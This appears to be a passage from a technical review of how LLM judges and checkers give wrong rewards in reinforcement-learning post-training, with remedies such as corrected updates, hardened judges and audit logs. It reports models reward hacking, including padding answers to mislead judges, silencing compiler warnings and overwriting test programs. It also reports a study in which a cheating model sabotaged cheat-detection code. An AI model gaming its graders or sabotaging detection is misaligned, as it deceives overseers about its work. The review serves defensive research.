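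Fooling the judge is also unlikely to explain the whole rise from 38.5% to 53.5% over the full training. Even if every patch that the judge accepted from the base model was correct, more than a quarter of the final model's accepted patches would have to be wrong to cancel the gain. The audit found that 10% were wrong, with an upper confidence limit of 21%. This comparison leaves out correct patches that the judge rejected. A smaller amount of exploitation could still have gone unnoticed.

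The researchers did not test different rates of missing verdicts. The judge gave no rewards in the compile-only run, and the other runs had an unreported, probably low rate of failed and skipped checks. The study therefore can't show how much harm a rate of, say, 5% does, or whether it matters which patches lose their verdicts. Testing this would require deliberately withholding some verdicts.

### Checkers with an answer key

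Mathematics offers clearer evidence of exploitation, because an answer key makes it easier to see when a reward is wrong. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using several checkers. In their tests, rule-based checkers, which compare an answer with the key by fixed procedures, almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14% of correct ones. The researchers therefore had a small language model recheck the answers that the rules rejected.

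To detect exploitation, the study used GPT-4o to grade answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. GPT-4o is itself a judge, but its grades agreed closely with those of human annotators on a separate sample of 1,000 answers (a kappa of 0.93).

| Checker | Best average accuracy on six benchmarks | Training reward compared with GPT-4o's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0% | Close throughout |
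| Rules, then an untuned 1.5B model | 57.3% | Close throughout |
| Rules, then the same 1.5B model after fine-tuning | 55.6% | Far too high after about 450 iterations |

Fine-tuning made the small model a better checker on a fixed set of answers. It recovered 62% of the correct answers that the rules had rejected, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. In training, however, the fine-tuned checker was the one that the model being trained learned to exploit. The reward jumped at around iteration 450, GPT-4o's grades fell steeply towards the end, and accuracy on the benchmarks collapsed. The 55.6% in the table comes from the best checkpoint, so it understates the damage to a developer who kept the last one.

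The untuned checker had similar weaknesses. When Huang and colleagues tested it on six main types of deliberately bad answer, it accepted between 5% and 26% of each type. They suggest that the model in training was too weak to find these flaws. Chance may also have mattered. The model learned to produce two kinds of worthless output against the fine-tuned checker, yet in the direct tests one of these had fooled the untuned checker about twice as often as the fine-tuned one (21% against 11%). The direct tests revealed flaws but were a poor guide to which ones training would find.

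A model trained against another fine-tuned checker did not learn to exploit it. This checker has 3 billion parameters and returns its label without writing out any reasoning first. During training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's grades, and the model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 competition was still rising at the end. Huang and colleagues think that written reasoning gives a bad answer more opportunity to influence the checker. That may be right, but this checker was also twice the size of the one that failed and had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

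### Judges without a reference

Reasoning had a very different effect in an experiment on general requests, which have no answer key. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated scores from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as correct. They trained smaller judges to predict these scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some of the smaller judges gave a score directly, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then used each smaller judge to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters for up to 1,200 updates, and gpt-oss-120b graded the trained models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

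Every model trained with a judge that scored directly ended up reward hacking. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the stronger judge's scores rose at first and then fell. As in the simplified calculation, bad outputs took over after a period of real improvement. The direct judges ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger ones led to a higher peak and a later decline, but no judge prevented the decline, and neither did a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

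When models were trained with reasoning judges, the stronger judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster. The researchers inspected 100 answers from one of these models, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same strategy throughout. The model filled its answers with text that misled the judge instead of doing what the user had asked. The stronger judge also gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers made several attempts to warn it in its instructions.

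The trained Llama model also fooled GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark which GPT-4.1 judges by comparing pairs of answers, the Llama model scored 89.6%, while Gemini 2.5, a far more capable model, scored 85.2%. The other two models scored much lower on this benchmark. These judges are no longer current, and the experiment can't show whether newer ones would make the same mistake.

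The judges' agreement with the stronger judge before training barely predicted these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14-billion-parameter direct judge scored 87.8 and a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9. Yet the stronger judge gave low scores to models trained with the direct judge and high scores to models trained with the reasoning judge. Liu and colleagues trained another reasoning judge without examples of the stronger judge's reasoning. It scored 85.1, but the models trained with it fooled only that judge. A likely explanation is that a judge that learns to copy another's reasoning also copies its errors, so anything that fools the copy tends to fool the original.

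In these runs, the second model was stronger than the first but still missed the exploitation, which people noticed by reading the answers. Pipelines that rely on a second model to catch exploitation could therefore miss it too. For the same reason, the compile-repair study's 400 human labels are better evidence than another judge's approval would have been.

Huang and colleagues found that the checker without reasoning was the safe one, while Liu and colleagues found that every judge without reasoning failed. The difference in tasks probably explains most of this disagreement. Checking whether a final answer matches a key is a narrow task that a small model can learn to do from little more than the two expressions. Irrelevant text can affect the score much more easily when the task is to judge how good an essay is. The compile-repair judge is somewhere in between, because it has a reference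 repair but must decide which differences from it matter.

Gupta and Joshi report that some language model judges accept answers with almost no content, and that training can converge on such answers. In compile repair, the final build should stop most of these answers, but not patches that silence the compiler, which the judge mistakenly accepted more often than any other kind.

### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

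In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published evidence that damage from reward hacking can extend beyond the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in its prompt. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training runs, chosen because they allowed this kind of cheating.

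As expected, the model learned to get credit without solving the tasks, but its behaviour also changed when there was no reward to gain. It cooperated with users who had harmful aims, and its written reasoning sometimes included malicious goals or a plan to appear better behaved than it was. When the researchers asked it to write code to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of attempts. Ordinary safety training on chats made the model behave well in conversation, but some of the bad behaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

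When the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but its harmful behaviour in other settings largely disappeared. This suggests that learning to cheat had led to that behaviour because the model associated cheating with other kinds of misconduct.

The study provides limited evidence about judges. Its rewards came from automated tests, so it did not measure how often a model finds a flaw in a language model judge. The researchers also told the model about the cheats in advance and selected tasks where the cheats worked, because they were studying what happens after a model learns to cheat.

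The cheating was also blatant, while many of the false positives in the compile-repair audit look like ordinary bad programming. A programmer who switches off a warning may think it doesn't matter. If a lenient judge rewards such patches, the model may learn only careless repair, though it might learn something worse if it clearly recognised the patches as a way around the task. Li and colleagues evaluated their models only on compile repair, so their results can't settle this.

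### Flaws that training never finds

A judge can have serious flaws that never affect training, because an update can only reinforce outputs that the model has produced. The runs from the shared checkpoint in the compile-repair study had gone through about 400 updates with 64 attempts each, or about 25,600 attempts. If a model wrote a certain bad patch once in 100,000 attempts, the chance that it would appear at least once in such a run is 23%. The chance would be higher in a longer run or with a model that writes such patches more often.

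Several results collected by Gupta and Joshi show that models do not always learn to exploit flaws in how they are graded, and that the time they take varies. In one study, researchers deliberately built eight biases into judges. Models learned to exploit six of them, after between 68 and 478 updates, and took longer to find the biases that had less to do with the task. In another study, eight models could overwrite the program that tested their answers, but only two learned to do so.

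Previous exposure to cheating made the consequences worse. When the researchers first trained models on worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained cheating, two of six began to cheat within 100 updates. That share was only slightly larger than the two of eight that cheated without the examples, but the real performance of these two models collapsed, whereas without the examples it had only stopped improving. Developers often train a new model on an older one's outputs, so cheating learned from a faulty judge could spread to models that never encountered that judge.

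A model that rarely cheats in one setting can still cheat in another. Llama-3.1-8B barely cheated in the experiment with the worked examples, even after seeing them, but it produced the answers that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Its earlier low rate of cheating may reflect what it happened to try more than a general tendency to do the task honestly.

A more capable judge can also reduce exploitation. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges graded medical answers against lists of criteria. During training with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, the share did not grow. Kimi-K2.5 is much larger than the judges in the experiments by Huang and Liu and their colleagues, which may be one reason why the audit found no sign of growing exploitation.

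Honest behaviour early in training may not last, however. When models could alter the program that scored them, some tried to cheat, failed and went back to solving the tasks, but later succeeded at cheating. This happened most readily when honest attempts rarely earned a reward. In compile repair, the builds that the model almost never fixes are therefore worth monitoring separately, because an average over all builds would hide them.

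## Repairing the check and the labels

A developer who suspects bad rewards can improve the check, adjust the training update for the check's known errors, or find and remove wrong labels. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on mathematics, usually against a single kind of error. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. Applying these results to compile repair therefore involves some guesswork.

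### Giving the judge more evidence

In Agent World Model, the system of simulated shops and booking services, Wang and colleagues combined a judge with a program that compares the database before and after each attempt. The judge makes the final decision, so it can overrule the program, for example when a timeout has left the database in an odd state. They also trained some agents with only the program and others with only the judge, which in that case read only what the agent had done. The table gives scores on BFCLv3, a benchmark that tests how well models call software tools.

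| Model in training | Before training | Judge alone | Program alone | Judge with the program's findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |

The combination also did best at every model size on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. The 14B model's score fell from 36.7% to 31.0% with the judge alone and to 29.5% with the program alone, but rose to 39.0% with both. On a third benchmark, the combination tied with the judge alone at the smallest size and scored highest at the other two.

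The gap between the program and the combined check could also have arisen because the program alone gave only 1 or 0, while the combined check also gave 0.1 for partial completion. With GPT-5 as the judge, the combined check cost about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 attempts, or less than a fifth of a cent per attempt.

The judge can also return "environment error", but the reward for this label is 0, the same as for an agent's mistake, so the label helps people reading the logs but doesn't change the update. This may be less unfair than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues attribute most of these errors to specific agent actions.

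A compile-repair pipeline could give its judge similar evidence. A short program can detect whether a patch switches off a warning, comments out code or deletes a function call. At best, this evidence would make the judge reject the 17 blunt workarounds that it wrongly accepted in the human audit and change nothing else, which would raise the share of accepted patches that are correct from 88% to 96% (176 of 183). Automatically rejecting patches that the program flags would be riskier than telling the judge about them, because developers sometimes switch off a warning for a good reason.

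### Better tests

Tests provide a different kind of evidence because they run the code. *Themis*, by Ye, Liu and colleagues, describes a system that generates tests for programming-competition problems. The system extracts the limits a problem sets on its inputs, has a language model write a program that produces inputs within them, and filters out invalid tests. The tests detected 95% of errors, and models trained with them improved by 3 to 5 percent on three coding benchmarks, about as much as models trained with manually curated tests. Competition problems state their input limits exactly, but a failed build in a large repository does not come with such limits.

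Developers can also repair the tests they have. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit from Zhang's study of weak tests. The audit sampled 16 programs per task to predict where the tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of those false rewards. The repair would probably have helped little in that study, because the false rewards had barely affected accuracy. In another case, an automated loop fixed 9 of 11 exploitable coding tasks for $3.60.

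Tests for whole repositories still need checking before anyone relies on them. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems, were broken.

Requiring a patch to pass both tests and a judge can work well if neither rejects much correct code. Suppose the tests accept 95% of correct patches and 30% of incorrect ones, and the judge accepts 90% and 20%. If their errors are independent, 85.5% of correct patches and 6% of incorrect ones pass both. Youden's J is 0.80 for the combination, compared with 0.65 for the tests alone and 0.70 for the judge alone. Requiring the two Qwen judges to agree on formal statements gave a lower J than using either alone, because each already rejected many valid statements.

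### Which check comes first

When a pipeline has several checks, a patch that fails an essential one can still collect points from another. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in an early version of a system that trains a 4-billion-parameter model to write tools. Each tool is a Python function with a description that tells other models how to call it. If the description names a function that isn't in the code, the tool is unusable. A fixed rule gave such tools 0, but the judge only halved its score for the same fault.

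In the paper's example, the judge gives a broken tool 0.4, which at a weight of 0.5 makes its total reward 0.2. Even this small reward gives the tool an advantage of +2.65 if the other seven outputs in its group score 0, the same advantage a lone correct output would get. Tam and colleagues therefore advise setting the judge's credit to 0 whenever an essential check fails, or using the judge only to rank outputs that pass.

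Their evidence for this is weaker than the arithmetic. The share of tools that failed the fixed rules fell from 34.9% to 2.6% over the first five updates, then rose to 23.9% and 28.6% in the next two. The researchers blame the judge's partial credit. But they also say the pipeline stopped these tools before they reached the judge, in which case the judge couldn't have given them credit. They don't report a second run with the fix, so the cause remains uncertain.

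The final system's accuracy on unseen reasoning tasks was 78.3% with a judge and 67.8% without one. On questions about images, its accuracy was the same either way. Fixed rules can catch a missing function, but they don't measure whether a tool is well designed.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the order of checks more directly in *ReCode*. A reward model scores the reasoning that a coding model writes before its program, and this score counts only if the program passes every test. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B trained this way averaged 58.5% accuracy over several coding benchmarks, compared with 54.9% when trained with only the tests and a format check. When the researchers added the reasoning score regardless of the tests, the score rose almost to its maximum within 50 steps while accuracy stagnated. Weighting the score by the share of tests passed also did worse than requiring the program to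 pass them all.

Code that gets no credit from the model can still get partial credit from the compiler and tests. Fan and colleagues also tried a graded reward from these checks, with −1 for code that doesn't compile, −0.6 for a crash, −0.3 for failed tests and +1 for passing every test. After 400 steps, accuracy on LiveCodeBench was 24.1% with the graded reward, 25.3% with the gated reasoning score and 27.1% with both. The combination did slightly worse than the gated score on the hardest problems, but its higher average suggests that partial credit from a reliable check can work together with strict conditions on a model's score.

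The layered reward in the compile-repair study already has this order, since the judge can add to the compiler's 0.5 only when the build succeeds.

A gated score also produces updates in groups where every output passes the tests. Fan and colleagues count this as a benefit, since the model would otherwise learn nothing from such a group. However, if seven correct programs have a reasoning score of 0.60 and the eighth has 0.61, dividing by the standard deviation gives the eighth an advantage of about +2.65. Few judges are precise enough for a 0.01 difference to justify an update of that size.

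### Asking a second checker

An appeal sends a rejected output to another checker. Cai and colleagues used this method for mathematical answers, with fixed rules as the first checker and TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, as the second. Appealing a random sample is enough to estimate how often the rules reject correct answers. Suppose the rules accept 400 answers and reject 600, and TinyV overturns 6 of a random 60 rejections. That implies about 60 false negatives in all, so the false-negative rate is

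60 / (60 + 400) = 13%

This assumes that every answer the rules accept is correct, which is reasonable for strict rules but not for a language model judge. It also assumes that TinyV is right. The estimate changes as training continues, so the software keeps a moving average.

The pipeline can raise the reward of an answer whose verdict is overturned on appeal, or it can use the estimated rate to correct the whole update. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

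| Model | Before training | Rules | Language model judge | Rules with appeals | Rules with a corrected update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Raising an answer's reward when TinyV overturned its rejection left three of the four models worse off than using the rules alone, perhaps because some of those rejections were right. The corrected update gained 1.4 to 2.4 points over the rules. Gupta and Joshi report that TinyV's own developers got a better result from appeals, gaining 2.6 to 2.8 points while adding 6% to the time per step. Huang and colleagues' mixed checker worked in much the same way and gained 2.3 points, but it added 25.7% to the training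 time.

For compile repair, appeals against rejections look unpromising because, according to the audit, only about 8 of every 100 rejected patches are correct. If a second judge accepts 90% of correct patches and 20% of incorrect ones, it would accept about 7 of those 8 but also about 18 of the 92 incorrect patches, so appeals would create more wrong labels than they removed.

A second judge is much more useful for patches that have no verdict. If half of 100 unchecked patches are correct, giving all of them 0.5 produces 50 wrong labels. The same second judge would produce 15, with 5 false negatives and 10 false positives. It would need a higher token limit than the first judge, or the longest patches would still have no verdict.

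### Correcting the update

Cai and colleagues derive two corrections from a checker's error rates. Let ρ₀ be the false-positive rate, ρ₁ the false-negative rate and R the checker's reward of 0 or 1. The backward correction replaces R with

R̂ = (R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

For a judge with a false-positive rate of 20% and a false-negative rate of 10%, the correction changes the reward for an acceptance from 1 to 1.14 and the reward for a rejection from 0 to −0.29. Correct patches then receive 1 on average and incorrect ones 0, as they would from a perfect judge. The correction divides by Youden's J, as the Rogan–Gladen formula does, so it is unstable for a weak judge. At a J of 0.1, the difference between the two rewards grows from 1 to 10.

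The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It multiplies an output's gradient by

- ρ₁ − 1 if the checker rejects the output;
- ρ₁ if the checker accepts it.

For the same judge, these weights are −0.9 and +0.1. Correct patches then have an average weight of 0 and incorrect ones −0.7. The update makes incorrect patches less likely, which leaves more probability for the correct ones.

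Neither correction has any effect in ordinary GRPO, because both only scale and shift the original rewards, and GRPO's normalization undoes this. Cai and colleagues therefore apply the corrected values to the gradient without normalizing them within the group.

This makes it hard to tell why the method works. If the error rates are constant and J is positive, the uncorrected rewards already point the average update in the right direction. Dropping the normalization also changes training in other ways. For example, when all eight outputs in a group are rejected, GRPO makes no update, but the forward correction makes all eight less likely. The results also hardly changed when the researchers set the correction's false-negative rate anywhere between 10% and 30% instead of at the true 20%. Much of the gain may therefore come from the different form of the update rather than from knowing the error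 rate.

The corrections have a clear limit when errors depend on the output. Suppose the judge always accepts patches that switch off a warning. After the backward correction, each of these patches gets about 1.14, while correct repairs average 1. The bad patches still earn more, because a formula with two constants treats every accepted patch alike. In Cai and colleagues' derivation, the remaining error is

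Cov(w, G | R*)

where w is the output's weight, G is its gradient and R* is the reward it deserves. This covariance is zero if, among equally correct outputs, the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with what the output contains. Otherwise it usually isn't.

The corrections can still help in such cases. In one test, the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats but 45% in unusual ones. Uncorrected training lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the forward correction raised it to 31.9%. But Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even when it used the true error rates. They also found no test of either correction against an exploitable false positive.

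The backward correction could be extended to missing verdicts by using separate error rates for short and long patches. If 30% of verdicts on long patches go missing and count as rejections, the judge effectively accepts 63% of correct long patches and 14% of incorrect ones. The correction then gives an accepted long patch a reward of 1.76 and an accepted short one 1.14, so correct patches of both lengths receive an average reward of 1. This only works if correct and incorrect long patches lose their verdicts equally often.

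### Hardening a judge or adding more judges

Hardening means training the judge to reject outputs it has wrongly accepted. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched for short pieces of text that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge on them. Over ten training runs against the judge, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42. The median fell from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the difference in averages. Hardening also prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets.

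Hardening the judges didn't remove the underlying weakness. A new search found other text that the hardened judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time. The study also used only one pairing of judge and trained model. In another study, training a judge on cut-off answers labelled as wrong reduced its acceptance of known trick phrases to 0.1%, but the researchers didn't use that judge to train a model.

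Adding judges helps less than one would expect from their number. According to one study in the survey, nine frontier models together provided about as much information as two independent judges. The survey-sampling formula used earlier for clustered errors gives a correlation of 0.44 between judges in this case. At that correlation, a hundred judges would provide only as much information as 2.3 independent ones.

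Some methods give less weight to judges that tend to make the same mistakes. One such method beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but in another study, combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between real judges and independent ones. Neither study used the combined votes in training. A panel also leaves more patches with a missing vote. If each of three judges independently fails on 2% of patches, 5.9% of patches lack at least one vote, so the pipeline needs a rule for handling them.

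An occasional trusted check can limit the damage from a bad judge. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker every 10 steps was enough to delay learning where it would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing a collapse required using it every 2 steps, and the model still produced the text that the faulty checker rewarded. For compile repair, a trusted check might mean human review or carefully audited tests, and few developers could afford either for half of all updates.

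### Finding wrong labels in a running pipeline

The remedies so far don't identify which rewards in an existing run are wrong. The six steps below, each with a precedent in published work, can help. The last column gives extensions inferred from the evidence on judge errors and missing verdicts.

| Step | Published practice | Inferred extension |
|---|---|---|
| Store the reason with every reward | Mishra and colleagues keep the original reward and error flags | Record why each verdict is missing |
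| Track missing verdicts | Tam and colleagues log each type of structural failure separately | Break missing verdicts down by length, prompt and training step |
| Insert patches of known quality | Huang and colleagues tested checkers on deliberately bad answers | Send known patches through the live pipeline |
| Judge a sample again offline | Liu and colleagues rechecked suspicious high scores in OmniStepBench | Include rejections and missing verdicts |
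| Have people label late outputs | Li and colleagues audited patches from four checkpoints | Include patches without a verdict |
| Retrain on cleaner labels | Zhu and Kang compared original with corrected data | Remove only the missing verdicts |

The log should record which of the six causes, from timeouts to refusals, led to each failed check, and which rule led to each skipped one. It should also contain the judge's version and full reply, the number of calls, the lengths of the prompt and patch, and the training step. With these records, a developer can recalculate the advantages in every group under a different rule for missing verdicts, without new training.

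Missing verdicts can be a serious problem for long patches even when the average rate is low. If about 50 of the 64 attempts in each compile-repair batch compile, 100 updates involve about 5,000 semantic checks. At a missing-verdict rate of 2%, about 100 of those checks return no verdict. If all of them fall on the longest tenth of patches, about one in five of those patches has no verdict.

The same log can show whether missing verdicts cluster by prompt. If 2% of verdicts go missing independently and all eight patches in a group compile, about 1% of groups will lack two or more verdicts, or about 8 of the 800 groups in 100 updates. Several times that number would suggest that certain build errors regularly cause the judge to fail.

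Tam and colleagues suggest an alert when more than 10% of outputs fail their structural check. Their run started at 34.9%, so a fixed threshold would have triggered at the start, when failures are normal. A 10% threshold is too high for missing verdicts, because independent losses at that rate affect more than half of all groups. A sudden rise from the usual level is probably a better warning sign.

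The patches of known quality should include correct repairs that look different from the reference, as well as bad ones, such as the one that deletes the withdrawal check. The pipeline should judge them along with the model's patches but leave them out of the update. Adding harmless comments to some of them tests the effect of length. If the judge accepts a short repair but gives no verdict on the same repair with 2,000 lines of comments, the length caused the missing verdict.

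Known patches can only test for mistakes that somebody has thought of. Even if the judge rejects all 50 patches of one bad type, its real acceptance rate for that type could be as high as 6%.

Judging a sample again offline allows more time, a higher token limit and a different model. For OmniStepBench, Liu and colleagues chose a second judge from another model family but also showed it the first judge's score and reasons, which may have made it more likely to agree. Their procedure could lower a score to zero but never raise one, so it couldn't find false negatives.

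The acceptance rate is the most useful result for missing verdicts. Suppose the judge accepts 56% of the compiled patches on which it gives a verdict, and an offline check accepts 70 of 100 patches without a verdict. If the two judges are about equally strict, correct repairs lack verdicts more often than bad ones. At the price Wang and colleagues paid, 100 more verdicts would cost about 18 cents, although long patches would cost more.

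Human reviewers should see patches from late in training, when the model may have learned new ways to fool the judge. If a new kind of bad patch makes up 2% of acceptances, labelling 150 accepted patches instead of 50 would reduce the chance of missing it from 36% to 5%. The reviewers should also say whether each reference repair is correct, a check that the compile-repair audit left out.

Retraining takes the most compute of any step, so it makes sense to recalculate the old advantages first. If removing the missing verdicts changes the sign of very few advantages, a new run probably isn't worthwhile. Otherwise, two runs can start from the same checkpoint and differ only in how they treat unchecked patches: one gives them 0.5, and the other removes them before normalization.

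One pair of runs can only detect a large effect. The layered and step-scored models had different results on 52 of the 400 evaluation samples, which gives a margin of error of about 3.5 points. That margin doesn't include the variation between training runs with different random seeds. A developer could make the effect easier to measure by withholding 10% or 20% of verdicts, at random in one run and only on long patches in another.

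### What to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a list of details that every training study should report. For a run with a judge, the most relevant are:

- the judge's name, version, settings and output limit;
- its false-positive and false-negative rates on the trained model's own outputs, at the start and end of training;
- its rate of invalid responses;
- its results on outputs designed to fool it;
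- a trusted score alongside the training reward;
- results from the final checkpoint as well as the best one, with several random seeds;
- whether anyone audited the reference labels.

The compile-repair study does well on the judge, its errors and the references, but it doesn't give the rate of invalid responses or repeat its main training runs.

A rate of invalid responses is also incomplete for a pipeline like this one, because it covers unreadable answers and perhaps timeouts but not patches that the pipeline never sent to the judge. A fuller report would count failed and skipped checks separately and state the reward for each, in a sentence like this invented one: "Of 21,000 compiled patches, 310 had failed checks and 95 had skipped checks, and all 405 received 0.5."
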